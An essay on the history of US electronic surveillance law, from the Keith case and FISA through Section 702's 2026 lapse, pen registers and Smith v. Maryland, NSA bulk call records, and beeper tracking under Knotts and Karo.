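The Supreme Court took up the issue in a case about a bombing. Prosecutors charged three members of the White Panther Party, a radical group in Michigan, with conspiring to destroy government property, and charged one of them, Lawrence Plamondon, with dynamiting a CIA office in Ann Arbor. The government admitted that agents had overheard Plamondon on taps that Attorney General John Mitchell had approved without a warrant. Judge Damon Keith ordered it to give the defense the recorded conversations. The government challenged the order in what lawyers call the Keith case.

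The government argued that these taps were for gathering intelligence, not convicting anyone, that judges lacked the knowledge to assess security threats, and that telling a court about the taps risked leaks. In June 1972 the justices rejected all three arguments without a dissent. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that judges already handled sensitive and complex matters, including Title III applications. If senior officials could not explain a threat to a judge, he wrote, one might doubt that they had probable cause. He also warned that governments tend to suspect "those who most fervently dispute" their policies, so political speech is most at risk when the executive decides alone.

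The ruling required a warrant for taps on domestic groups. Powell said the Court was not deciding whether taps on foreign powers or their agents also needed one. He also invited Congress to write a separate standard for domestic security taps, perhaps with a special court to apply it. The government dropped the charges rather than disclose what it had overheard.

Over the next few years, several appeals courts allowed warrantless taps on foreign agents, while judges on the appeals court in Washington doubted that any such exception existed. Officials had a reason to want a statute because agents and telephone companies could not be sure that a tap was legal, and after the Church Committee, the president's assurance was a weak guarantee. Gerald Ford's attorney general, Edward Levi, helped draft a bill, and Jimmy Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) on October 25,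 1978.

### A secret court with its own standard

FISA created a court of federal trial judges, chosen by the chief justice, that meets in secret and normally hears only the government. To tap someone inside the United States for foreign intelligence, officials must show the court probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one and uses the phone line or account to be tapped.

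A FISA order depends mainly on who the target is, not on probable cause about a crime as an ordinary warrant does. The FBI can tap a foreign embassy without suspecting anyone in it of an offense. The test is stricter for "US persons", which covers citizens and permanent residents. A US person who secretly gathers intelligence for a foreign government counts as its agent only if the activity involves or may involve a crime, which is still a lower standard than Title III's. The Act also forbids treating a US person as a foreign agent solely for activities that the First Amendment protects, a response to the taps on King and the antiwar movement.

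Targets seldom learn of the surveillance. Prosecutors must disclose it if they use the results, but judges have almost never let a defendant see the application for the order. From 1979 to 2012, the FISA court refused about a dozen of roughly 34,000 applications, by EPIC's count. As with Title III, this count excludes weak applications that officials withdrew, rewrote or never filed.

The table sets these rules beside those of Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008.

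| | Title III (1968) | FISA (1978) | Section 702 (2008) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a judge approves | One tap | Surveillance of one target | A year's rules for choosing targets and handling data |
| What officials must show | Probable cause about a listed crime | Probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent | Procedures that limit targeting to foreigners abroad |
| Can the target be an American? | Yes | Yes, if the activity may involve a crime | No |
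| Longest order | 30 days | 90 days for most individuals, as first enacted | One year |
| Notice to the target | Normally within 90 days of the end | Only if the government uses the results in a proceeding | Only if the government uses the results in a proceeding |

### The lags from 1940 to 1978

Dating first use to 1940 understates the delay, since federal officials were already behind a tap in a neutrality case that came to light in 1916. Exposure could be dated to 1949, when the espionage case against Judith Coplon, a Justice Department analyst, revealed that the FBI had tapped her phones, or to 1975, when most of the public first learned of the political taps from the Church Committee. *Keith* set the first rule that officials accepted as binding on national security taps, and FISA extended the requirement for a judge's order to foreign intelligence.

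| Start date | To *Keith* (1972) | To FISA (1978) |
|---|---|---|
| First use (1940) | 32 years | 38 years |
| Coplon case (1949) | 23 years | 29 years |
| Church Committee (1975) | *Keith* came 3 years earlier | 3 years |

The lag could arguably be counted as zero, because a national rule already existed when Roosevelt wrote his memorandum. Section 605's prohibition, in force since 1934, began with the words "no person" and made no exceptions. The executive branch decided that the rule did not apply to it, and for 32 years neither Congress nor the courts forced it to reconsider.

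### The 2001 program

Congress meant FISA to end reliance on presidential authority by making it and Title III the exclusive means for electronic surveillance inside the United States. On October 4, 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept calls and emails without FISA orders. One end of the communication had to be abroad, and NSA staff had to have reason to link one party to al-Qaeda. The program also collected Americans' call records in bulk. Bush reauthorized it more than thirty times.

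The Justice Department later argued that Congress had implicitly allowed the program when it authorized force against al-Qaeda, and that the president had the power anyway as commander in chief. The Patriot Act, which Bush signed on October 26, 2001, weakens the first argument. It amended FISA at the administration's request, so officials could also have asked Congress to amend FISA to allow the program.

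*Bush Lets U.S. Spy on Callers Without Courts*, by James Risen and Eric Lichtblau, revealed the NSA's warrantless wiretapping program in the New York Times on December 16, 2005. The paper's editors had held the story for a year after the White House argued that publishing it would harm security. Bush confirmed and defended the program the next day. In August 2006 a federal judge in Detroit ruled it unlawful, but an appeals court threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them.

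In January 2007 the administration put the program under the FISA court. Within months another judge on that court ruled that officials needed probable cause for individual targets. Congress reversed the effect of that ruling in August 2007 with the Protect America Act, a six-month measure. Its replacement, the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008, contained Section 702 and gave the phone companies immunity from lawsuits over their part in the secret program.

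### What Section 702 allows

The best argument for the new law was that the network had changed. In 1978 Congress had required court orders for tapping cables inside the United States but not for intercepting most satellite traffic. By the 2000s international calls ran through fiber-optic cables, and foreigners kept their email with American companies. Officials therefore needed an individual order to read messages between two foreigners abroad, just because the messages passed through the United States or were stored there.

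Section 702 removed that requirement. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that describes their procedures for choosing targets, limiting what agencies keep about Americans, and searching the communications they collect. The FISA court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government then directs phone and internet companies to hand over the communications of targets its own analysts select.

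If an analyst selects the email address of a businessman in Dubai and his cousin in Ohio writes to him, the agency collects her messages along with his. An FBI agent can later search the stored data for her name, even though no judge has found probable cause about either of them. Tapping the cousin's own account would have required that finding.

*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the anoni.net community's summary of official reports, lists 349,823 Section 702 targets for 2025. It reports 119,383 FBI searches for Americans' data in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026), a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, a research and advocacy group, testified that the true number of searches may be much higher because the FBI has failed to track all of them.

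Courts have done little to settle whether the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for Americans' communications. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to Section 702 by five votes to four because the plaintiffs, who included lawyers and journalists with foreign contacts, could not show that the government had intercepted their communications. The FISA court has accepted the searches. In December 2024 a federal judge in Brooklyn ruled that they generally do require a warrant, but the ruling does not bind other courts, and the judge refused to exclude the evidence because agents had acted in good faith.

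### The lags from 2001 to 2008

The government began this warrantless surveillance in 2001, and it was exposed in 2005. The Protect America Act of 2007 can count as the first national rule for it, but that act was a stopgap, so 2008, when Section 702 was enacted, is the better date to use. There is still no warrant rule for searches of Americans' messages, so that case remains open.

| Start date | To Protect America Act (2007) | To Section 702 (2008) | To a warrant rule for searching Americans' messages (open, to December 2026) |
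|---|---|---|---|
| First use (2001) | 6 years | 7 years | At least 25 years |
| Exposure (2005) | 2 years | 3 years | At least 21 years |

The 2008 law came three years after the practice it addressed was exposed, the same interval as between the Church Committee's investigation and FISA. But the two laws had opposite effects. In 1978 Congress restricted a practice that officials had carried on without a statute. In 2008 it legalized much of a practice that FISA had forbidden, though it also added yearly court review and required agencies to get a court order before targeting Americans abroad. The short lag in 2008 reflects how badly the agencies wanted the law.

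### The fight over renewal in 2026

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The last renewal ran to April 20, 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 17 | The FISA court issues its order renewing the program's certification for a year |
| April 17 | After the House defeats renewals of five years and 18 months, Congress extends the law to April 30 |
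| April 29 | The House passes a three-year renewal, which the Senate does not take up |
| April 30 | Congress extends the law to June 12; the House vote is 261 to 111 |
| June 5 | A motion to take up renewal fails in the Senate, 47 to 52 |
| June 11 | The House rejects a three-week extension, 198 to 218 |
| June 12 | Section 702 expires |

Lawmakers from both parties want agents to get a judge's approval before they search for an American's messages in what the program has collected. Michigan Public's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) quotes testimony by Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, who argued that agents should not need a second permission to look at information the government already has. Intelligence officials add that a warrant rule would make the program less useful. Senator Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, replies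 that nobody has shown why a rule with emergency exceptions would have that effect, and that Congress never seriously considered searches of this kind in 2008.

Baker's argument would be stronger if a judge had approved each target of the original collection, as happens under Title III. Under Section 702, no one singles out the American until the search, so a judge could not ask for a reason before then.

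Instead of a warrant, the House's three-year bill required FBI agents to get a lawyer's approval for targeted searches and to justify each one in writing, with up to five years in prison for deliberate misuse. It failed because House Republicans had attached a ban on a government digital currency. In June, a personnel dispute blocked an extension. The Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026) reports that most Democrats withheld their votes because President Donald Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing official, acting director of national intelligence. Some Republicans also voted no because the extension had no warrant requirement.

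Collection continued anyway, because the 2008 act keeps existing orders in force until they expire, which for this certification is March 17, 2027. Senator Mark Warner said that companies might stop cooperating without the law's protection from lawsuits (The Washington Times, 2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the protection still covers existing directives, and that in 2008 the FISA court upheld its power to enforce directives issued under the expired Protect America Act.

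In November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill before the new Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, meets in January. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) quotes Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports Section 702 and is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, urging colleagues to act before then because next year's version would be "very different". Wyden said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to real reform. *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (Demand Progress, 2026) announced a letter from 27 groups opposing the use of the defense bill to restore the law. As of November 18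 negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702, and a summary published on December 4 still described the question as open.

### What an expiry date does

A surveillance power under an ordinary statute continues unless Congress acts, so critics must win both chambers and the president's signature to limit it. If the statute has an expiry date, or sunset, the power ends unless its supporters find the votes to renew it. A group too small to pass a reform can then refuse to vote for renewal until it gets that reform.

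For Section 702 this has produced regular debates and modest changes. Congress has had to return to the subject every two to six years, whereas it left FISA's distinction between cables and satellites in place for 29 years. Each full renewal passed without a warrant rule. The closest vote came in 2024, when the House split 212 to 212 on a warrant amendment. Proton, an encrypted email company, cites the tie as proof of broad support. The 2024 act wrote the FBI's internal rules for searches into law, but the number of searches had already fallen to 57,094 in 2023, after the FBI changed its own procedures, so more than half of the decline came before Congress acted.

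A deadline also lets supporters of renewal warn of an intelligence gap. A divided Congress can pass a short extension instead of deciding, as it did twice in April 2026. When it decides then depends on what else is in dispute.

The one-year certifications weaken the threat of expiry. The FISA court issued its order 34 days before the April deadline, which protected the agencies from the immediate consequences of a failed vote and reduced pressure on their supporters to compromise. The sunset also applied to the whole 2008 title, so the requirement for a court order to target Americans abroad expired along with the power that critics wanted to limit.

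If Congress passes nothing by March 17, 2027, officials will generally need an individual FISA order for each target, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could not seek 349,823 such orders a year. In June the Republican chairmen of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees urged the administration to look for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, "if necessary", to draft an executive order authorizing the surveillance.

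## Pen registers and the bulk collection of call records

Title III and FISA chiefly protect what people say on the telephone. Much weaker rules protect the numbers they dial, because Congress in 1968 and the Supreme Court in 1979 decided that a list of numbers needed little protection. A generation later, government lawyers used the Court's decision to defend the daily collection of millions of Americans' call records.

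### What a pen register records

A pen register records the numbers dialed from a telephone line. Early machines sat in the phone company's central office and responded to the electrical pulses of a rotary dial. In *United States v. Guglielmo* (1965), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described one that marked each digit as dashes on a paper tape and disconnected itself before anyone could answer. It picked up no speech and could not show whether the call went through.

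According to *Pen Registers After Smith v. Maryland* (Applegate and Applegate, 1980), later models also recorded the date and time of each call, and a pen register, unlike a wiretap, needs nobody to monitor it. A related device, the trap and trace, records the numbers of incoming callers. One entry in these records reveals less than a minute of conversation would, but a few months of entries can show which doctors, lawyers and political groups a person calls.

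Phone companies already used pen registers to check bills, detect fraud and trace obscene calls, so police only had to ask for one. The earliest documented government use is in the court case *Guglielmo*, in which Internal Revenue Service agents investigating illegal betting in Illinois asked the local phone company to put a pen register on two men's lines and used the tapes to get search warrants. The case has a 1964 docket number in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, so agents had used the device by then and perhaps well before.

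The court dismissed the indictments. Section 605 of the Communications Act, the 1934 law that kept wiretap evidence out of federal trials, barred people from divulging even the "existence" of a communication without the sender's consent. The phone company had told the agents about calls without the parties' consent. A federal appeals court read the section the same way in 1966, so in the states that court covered, federal law kept investigators from using pen registers in this way.

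Two years later Congress lifted the ban, in its first decision about pen registers. Title III limited section 605 to radio messages, and the Senate committee wrote in its report on the bill that using a pen register "would be permissible", citing the 1966 ruling as a contrary view.

### Why Title III left them out

In March 1976 a federal judge in Manhattan found probable cause and let FBI agents put pen registers on two telephones at an illegal gambling business for up to 20 days. New York Telephone told the agents where the lines were but refused to lease them the spare lines they needed to install the devices unnoticed, and suggested they string their own cables. The agents searched the neighborhood for four days and found no place to string them without alerting the gamblers. The company argued that only a wiretap order under Title III could force it to help.

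The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). Title III regulated "interception", which Congress had defined as the "aural acquisition" of a communication's contents, and a pen register does not capture sound. The statute gave the company some support, because it then defined contents to include the identity of the parties and the existence of the communication. But the justices reasoned that a pen register does not reveal even those, since it shows neither who is speaking nor whether anyone answered the phone. All nine agreed that Title III did not apply.

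The justices ruled five to four that a judge could order the company to help even though no statute specifically provided for it. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that Congress had never given federal judges the power to authorize pen registers. He warned that courts should not expand police powers in small steps merely because the first step seems harmless.

The FBI in this case had what amounted to a warrant. The appeals court had held that the Fourth Amendment applied to pen registers, neither side disputed this, and the Supreme Court left the question open. Applegate and Applegate list several other appeals courts that had assumed the same. So in 1977 federal agents were often following a warrant rule that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court had set.

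### Smith v. Maryland

That practice lost its legal basis two years later, in a case that began in March 1976 when a man robbed Patricia McDonough in Baltimore. She described to police the robber and a 1975 Monte Carlo she had seen near the scene. She then began to receive threatening and obscene calls from a man who identified himself as the robber. During one call he asked her to step onto her porch, and she saw the Monte Carlo moving slowly past.

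Police spotted a similar man and car in McDonough's neighborhood and traced the license plate to Michael Lee Smith. The next day, the phone company put a pen register on his home line at the request of the police, who had no warrant. It recorded a call to McDonough the same day. Police used that call to get a warrant to search his house, where they found a phone book with the page for her name turned down. McDonough then picked Smith out of a lineup.

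In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held, 5 to 3 with one justice not participating, that police use of a pen register was not a search and so had not required a warrant. Writing for the majority, Justice Harry Blackmun applied the two-part privacy test that courts had drawn from *Katz*.

In Smith v. Maryland (1979), Justice Harry Blackmun doubted that callers expect the numbers they dial to stay private. He reasoned that they know they must give the number to the phone company to complete a call, and that they see their long-distance calls listed on the monthly bill. Most phone books also told them that the company could help trace unwelcome callers.

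Even if Smith had expected privacy, Blackmun thought the expectation unreasonable, because Smith had chosen to give the number to the phone company. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Court had applied to a man's bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976), a caller takes the same risk as a bank depositor, that the company will pass on what he tells it. Smith's lawyers had conceded that he could not claim privacy in a number he gave to a human operator, and Blackmun did not think that replacing operators with switches should change the result.

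Smith also argued that he had reason to think nobody would record the number he dialed, because his call to McDonough was local and phone companies did not usually keep records of local calls. Blackmun replied that the company's freedom to record the number was what counted, and that Smith's theory would make constitutional rights depend on how a company drew its local calling zones.

Justice Potter Stewart pointed out in dissent that the phone company's equipment also carries a caller's words and could record them, yet *Katz* protects those words. If sharing information with the phone company ended its privacy, conversations would be unprotected too. He added that few people would be happy to have a list of the numbers they had called broadcast to the world, since it could reveal intimate details of their lives.

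Justice Thurgood Marshall rejected the idea that callers accept a risk, because accepting a risk requires a choice and many people's only alternative was to do without a telephone. He also thought the majority's reasoning let the government weaken the Fourth Amendment just by announcing surveillance. Officials could declare that they would open a random sample of letters, and everyone who mailed a letter afterward would have accepted the risk. The majority had recognized this problem and suggested in a footnote that courts might need a different test if the government had conditioned people to expect surveillance, but it did not say how the test would work.

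Marshall argued that judges should ask which risks people ought to have to accept in a free society. He was thinking of political groups and journalists with confidential sources, and cited cases in which the government had used warrantless telephone surveillance to trace reporters' sources and monitor political activity.

The majority has a reasonable answer to Stewart, which the Congressional Research Service sets out in its history of the third-party doctrine. The phone company only carries a caller's words to someone else, whereas the number is an instruction to the company itself. Courts have kept this distinction, applying the doctrine to the addresses on an email and a list of the websites someone visits, but not to the content of a call or an email. The doctrine is also consistent with other rulings that people lose protection for what they expose to outsiders, such as trash left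 on the curb.

Marshall's objection is harder to answer. The doctrine grew out of cases about informers, in which a suspect confided in someone who then went to the police. Applegate and Applegate argue that these cases are a poor model for a phone company, because a person chooses whom to confide in and expects a human listener to judge and remember what he hears. They want courts to consider why someone disclosed the information, how much at a time, and to whom. By those measures, dialed numbers are fairly private, because callers disclose them one at a time to a machine that needs them only to connect the call.

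They also distinguish between checking whether one suspect dials a particular number, as the Baltimore police did, and recording everything that a person or group dials in order to map their lives. The police in *Smith* had a victim, a suspect and a particular call to look for, but the Court's rule did not depend on any of those facts. Applegate and Applegate quote A. Miller's warning in *The Assault on Privacy* (1971) that a central computer analyzing the output of many pen registers would quickly reveal the dealings of a substantial group of people.

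### An order that judges must grant

After *Smith*, no federal rule restrained pen registers, because Section 605 no longer covered them, Title III never had, and the Fourth Amendment did not apply. Colorado's supreme court required a warrant under the state constitution in 1983, and Washington State's supreme court also rejected *Smith* in 1986, but neither ruling bound federal agents.

Congress returned to the subject because of newer technology. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, reported in *Federal Government Information Technology* (1985) that email, cellular phones and other inventions had "outstripped the existing statutory framework". The Electronic Communications Privacy Act followed in October 1986. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012), the act revised Title III to cover electronic messages, created a law on stored messages,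 and set rules for pen registers and trap and trace devices.

The Act makes it a crime to install a pen register without a court order, with exceptions such as a phone company's own business use. To get an order, a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. *18 U.S.C. § 3123* (2023) still provides that the court "shall enter" the order if it finds that the lawyer has made the certification, so the judge checks that the form is complete but not whether the claim on it is true.

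An order lasts up to 60 days, and a judge can renew it. The phone company may not tell the customer, and no one has to tell him later, although Title III requires such notice after a wiretap. The Act does not provide for excluding evidence that police obtain in violation of it. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* (1997) reports that no judge was known to have ever refused an application, and attributes this to the law, which does not let judges refuse.

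The national rule adopted in 1986 does not require a warrant, but it improved on the law of 1985, under which a detective could get the numbers by asking the phone company. A lawyer now has to sign a statement, and a court has a record of it.

### What the counts show

Counts of pen register use are incomplete. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts leaves pen registers out of its annual wiretap figures unless police use them together with a wiretap. The statute, as published by FindLaw, requires the attorney general to report to Congress each year on the orders that Justice Department agencies seek. These reports omit orders sought by state and local police and by federal agencies outside the department.

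In 1995 the Justice Department's agencies carried out 3,414 pen register orders on the phones of 7,899 people and 1,558 trap and trace orders on the phones of 3,902, according to *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age*, for a total of 4,972 orders. The total rose nearly sevenfold from just over 5,500 in 2001 to 37,616 in 2011, according to Softpedia's *US DOJ Ordered Pen Register Surveillance 37,616 Times in 2011*, which drew on documents the ACLU obtained through a freedom of information request. The ACLU's *Feds’ Use of Surveillance Devices Rises Sharply* (2012) adds 1,661 orders for email and network data in 2011.

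The Justice Department's pen register orders in 2011 outnumbered federal wiretap orders in 2015, the peak year for wiretaps, by about 27 to one. Some of the growth in orders must reflect the spread of cell phones, since investigators need three wiretaps or pen registers for a suspect with three phones. But the gap also shows the effect of stricter requirements, because a wiretap requires probable cause and people to listen, while a pen register requires only a signature.

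### Internet addresses

The 1986 Act defined a pen register as a device that decoded the numbers dialed on a telephone line. By the late 1990s investigators were using pen register orders to collect internet addressing data, such as the sender and recipient of an email, though the definition did not clearly fit. The Patriot Act of October 2001 rewrote the definition to cover such data.

Critics called this a vast new power, but Bellia (2004), in *Surveillance Law Through Cyberlaw's Lens*, argues that it mostly codified what the government was already doing. She adds that it closed a gap. If *Smith* meant that the Constitution did not protect addressing data, and the 1986 Act did not cover it either, agents might have been free to collect it without a court order.

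Bellia traces many of the law's problems to Congress's 1986 assumption that electronic messages were enough like telephone calls for similar rules to work for both. The line between content and metadata is less clear online, where a web address can disclose what someone is reading. It has blurred even on the telephone. When a customer calls a bank and then keys in an account number, those digits are content, but an ordinary pen register captures them. The Congressional Research Service reports that a few courts have required a full wiretap order where a pen register would capture such digits.

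She also thinks that legal scholars' emphasis on the Constitution has misled Congress, which can give police too much power, expecting judges to restore the balance. The history of pen registers fits this view. Congress left them out of Title III in 1968, when courts were limiting their use in other ways, and the Supreme Court removed the constitutional protection in 1979, when no statute restricted them.

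### From one suspect's phone to everyone's

The NSA began collecting call records in bulk from major phone companies alongside the warrantless wiretaps that President George W. Bush authorized in October 2001. Each record contained the two phone numbers and the time and length of the call, but not the callers' names or what they said. Under rules the FISA court later approved, the agency kept the records for five years. Analysts who had reason to link a number to terrorism could look up its contacts, then those numbers' contacts, then theirs. If every phone had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one such search would reach 1,010,100 numbers (100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000).

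The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) ran a similar program before the NSA did. USA Today reported in 2015 that from 1992 to 2013 the DEA had collected records of calls from the United States to as many as 116 countries.

Starting in 2004, the administration moved its bulk collection of metadata under the FISA court, one part at a time. In July 2004 the court allowed the NSA to collect internet addressing data in bulk under FISA's pen register provision, a program that lasted until 2011. In May 2006 it allowed the collection of phone records under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let officials demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. Relevance was also the test in the 1986 Act. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because analysts needed to search all of it to find the few suspicious connections.

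The FISA court relied on *Smith* to reject the constitutional objection. It reasoned that a caller has no protected interest in the numbers he dials, and that putting many callers' records together does not create one. The Congressional Research Service notes that several federal courts accepted this reasoning. Judge Richard Leon in Washington rejected it in December 2013, ruling that a brief record of one suspect's calls had little in common with five years of records on nearly everyone. Eleven days later, Judge William Pauley in New York followed *Smith* and upheld the program in *ACLU v. Clapper*.

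Both judges had good reasons. Trial courts must follow the Supreme Court, and *Smith* was about exactly this kind of data. But the majority in *Smith* had relied on the pen register's "limited capabilities". The computer that Miller imagined in 1971 now existed, and a searchable archive of the country's calls has very different capabilities from a pen register.

### Two exposures

The public could have learned of the program on May 11, 2006, when USA Today reported that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls with records from AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth. President Bush answered that the government was not trolling through the personal lives of millions of innocent people. BellSouth and Verizon denied the report's claims about them, and the newspaper later wrote that it could not confirm that they had contracts with the NSA. Lawsuits followed, but the plaintiffs had no document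 to prove their case.

The executive branch briefed the intelligence committees and offered other members of Congress a classified summary. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the program but could not describe it publicly, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how officials were interpreting the law. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered that it did not, at least not wittingly.

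On June 5, 2013, the Guardian published a secret FISA court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. It required a Verizon subsidiary to hand over each day the records of all its customers' calls, including local ones. The ACLU, one of those customers, sued within a week. Unlike the challengers of Section 702 a few months earlier, it could show that the government had collected records of its calls.

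The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reviewed the program and reported in January 2014. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation. The closest case involved a San Diego taxi driver who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali militant group, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway. Three of its five members concluded that Section 215 did not authorize the program and that the government should end it. Rachel Brand, one of the two who disagreed, thought that counting foiled plots undervalued a tool that officials could also use to rule out an American link to a foreign plot.

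In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York reversed Pauley's decision. The three judges held unanimously that "relevant" did not cover everyone's records, so they did not need to decide whether *Smith* applied. Section 215 lapsed at the end of that month for about a day, until Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act on June 2. The Senate approved the act by 67 votes to 32.

The Act ended bulk collection under Section 215, FISA's pen register provision and related powers. Officials must now limit their requests with a "specific selection term", such as a phone number. The term need not be a person. In its report for 2023, the Department of Justice counted three applications that named something other than an individual, an account or a personal device. Phone companies kept the call records, and the government could get those of a number and its contacts' contacts if the FISA court found reasonable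 suspicion of a link to terrorism, which is a lower standard than probable cause.

Bulk collection stopped at the end of November 2015. In 2018 the NSA deleted the records it had gathered through the Act's new system because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive, and it stopped using the system in early 2019. Congress let the authority expire in March 2020. A declassified study found that the system had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

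### The lags

No scandal exposed the police use of pen registers. The Chicago court published its opinion in 1965, but few people outside the legal profession would have read it, so a better date for exposure is 1977, when the Supreme Court decided *New York Telephone*. The first national rule was the 1986 Act. The warrant rule is still an open case.

| Start date (pen registers) | To the 1986 Act | To a warrant rule (open, to December 2026) |
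|---|---|---|
| First use (1964 or earlier) | At least 22 years | At least 62 years |
| *Guglielmo* (1965) | 21 years | At least 61 years |
| *New York Telephone* (1977) | 9 years | At least 49 years |

The table does not show that legal protection declined before the 1986 Act. Some federal courts treated pen registers as illegal until 1968, and several assumed until 1979 that agents needed a warrant. After seven years with no federal rule, Congress required a certificate in the 1986 Act, which only partly restored the protection of the mid-1960s. Agents still do not need a warrant because the Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Smith*, and its 2018 ruling on cell phone location records left *Smith* in place for dialed numbers.

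For the bulk collection of call records, the first national rule is the USA FREEDOM Act.

| Start date (bulk call records) | To the USA FREEDOM Act (2015) | To a warrant rule (open, to December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| First use by the NSA (2001) | 14 years | At least 25 years |
| USA Today report (2006) | 9 years | At least 20 years |
| Snowden leak (2013) | 2 years | At least 13 years |

Dating first use from the Drug Enforcement Administration's program would lengthen the lag to the Act from 14 years to 23.

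Congress took nine years to act if the count starts with the 2006 story, and two if it starts with the 2013 leak. The story put the essential fact on the front page of a national newspaper, so a critic can fairly say that Congress knew and did nothing for seven years before the leak. In Congress's defense, most members and nearly all voters had only a disputed report. The leak added an authentic court order, which officials could not deny and a plaintiff could take to court. Institutions seem to respond only when exposure comes with proof, so 2013 is the better date for judging how fast they respond to something they cannot ignore, although the government kept collecting people's call records throughout the nine years.

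The two-year figure was also partly a matter of luck. Section 215 had an expiry date, and an earlier reform bill had fallen two votes short in the Senate in November 2014. By 2015 the program's critics included the oversight board and a federal appeals court, and Clapper and the attorney general both supported the Act. The program had also found only one suspect, a taxi driver in San Diego, and agencies give up a tool more readily when it has produced so little.

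Pen registers have been far more useful to police, and the law has barely slowed their spread. Only their use for foreign intelligence has dwindled. The Department of Justice told Congress that the FBI did not apply for any foreign intelligence pen registers in the second half of 2023.

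## Beepers and GPS trackers on vehicles

Four years after *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to cars. A driver on a public road shows passersby where he is going, much as a caller tells the phone company which number he wants, so the Court held that police do not invade his privacy by tracking the car on that road. The police in that case used a beeper, which meant officers had to follow its signal. GPS trackers later let police track a car without following it, and judges disagreed throughout the 2000s about whether the ruling covered them.

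### Two devices

A beeper is a small radio transmitter that officers hide in a car, or in something a suspect will put in a car. It gives off a periodic signal that a receiver in the officers' vehicle picks up, which tells them roughly which way to drive. *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) puts the range at two to four miles and the crew at two officers, one to drive and one to work the receiver.

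The police trade magazine *Law & Order* ran an article on these transmitters in January 1973. Federal agents had used a beeper by 1975, when a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Holmes* on one they had attached to a suspect's van.

A GPS tracker calculates its position from satellite signals. It either stores a log that officers download later or sends its position to a computer over the cell phone network. Nobody has to be near the car, and the log shows every trip the car made, including those nobody had a reason to watch.

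### Knotts and the drum of chloroform

The Supreme Court's *United States v. Knotts* (1983) began when the chemical company 3M told Minnesota investigators that a former employee, Tristan Armstrong, had been stealing chemicals that could be used to make drugs. Armstrong was by then buying similar chemicals from a Minneapolis supplier. With the supplier's consent, officers put a beeper in a five-gallon drum of chloroform and followed the car that carried it away. A second man drove the drum into Wisconsin and began driving evasively, so the officers stopped following. They also lost the beeper's signal, but about an hour later, with help from a helicopter, they traced it to Leroy Knotts's cabin, where a search turned up a drug laboratory.

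All nine justices upheld the conviction. Justice William Rehnquist wrote that the driver had shown his route and stops to anyone who wanted to look, and that police following by car could have seen everything the beeper revealed. Knotts's lawyer warned that this reasoning would permit round-the-clock surveillance of any citizen without a judge's knowledge. Rehnquist replied that there was little sign of abuse, and if "dragnet-type law enforcement practices" ever appeared, "there will be time enough then" to consider whether other principles applied.

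This was a fair answer for a beeper, since officers who needed a helicopter to find one drum could not have tracked a whole city. But four justices declined to join the opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens objected to its suggestion that police may enhance their senses with any technology they like, which he thought *Katz* had rejected. Justice William Brennan wrote that the case would have been much harder if Knotts had challenged the planting of the beeper and not just its use, a point that decided the GPS case 29 years later.

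### Karo and the inside of a house

*United States v. Karo* (1984) was a Supreme Court case about a beeper that Drug Enforcement Administration agents put in a can of ether. The agents had learned that three men had ordered 50 gallons of ether from an informant to extract cocaine from imported clothing. Over almost five months, the ether passed through several houses and two storage facilities in New Mexico. The beeper was not precise enough to show which locker held the cans, so the agents found the right one by smell. When the ether reached a house in Taos, they used the beeper to confirm that the can was still inside and then applied for a search warrant.

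The Court held that this last use required its own warrant. An agent who secretly entered the house to look for the can would have been conducting a search, and the beeper let him learn the same fact from outside. The government objected that agents cannot know in advance where a can will go, so they would need a warrant every time. The Court called this "hardly a compelling argument" against the requirement.

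*Karo* set the first national rule on tracking devices, requiring a warrant to monitor them inside homes. The ruling did not help the defendants, because the agents had enough other evidence to justify searching the house. It also did not address tracking on public roads. In 1986 Congress let judges who approve a tracker allow its use outside their own districts, but it did not say when police need a judge's approval.

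### GPS trackers and a decade of conflicting rulings

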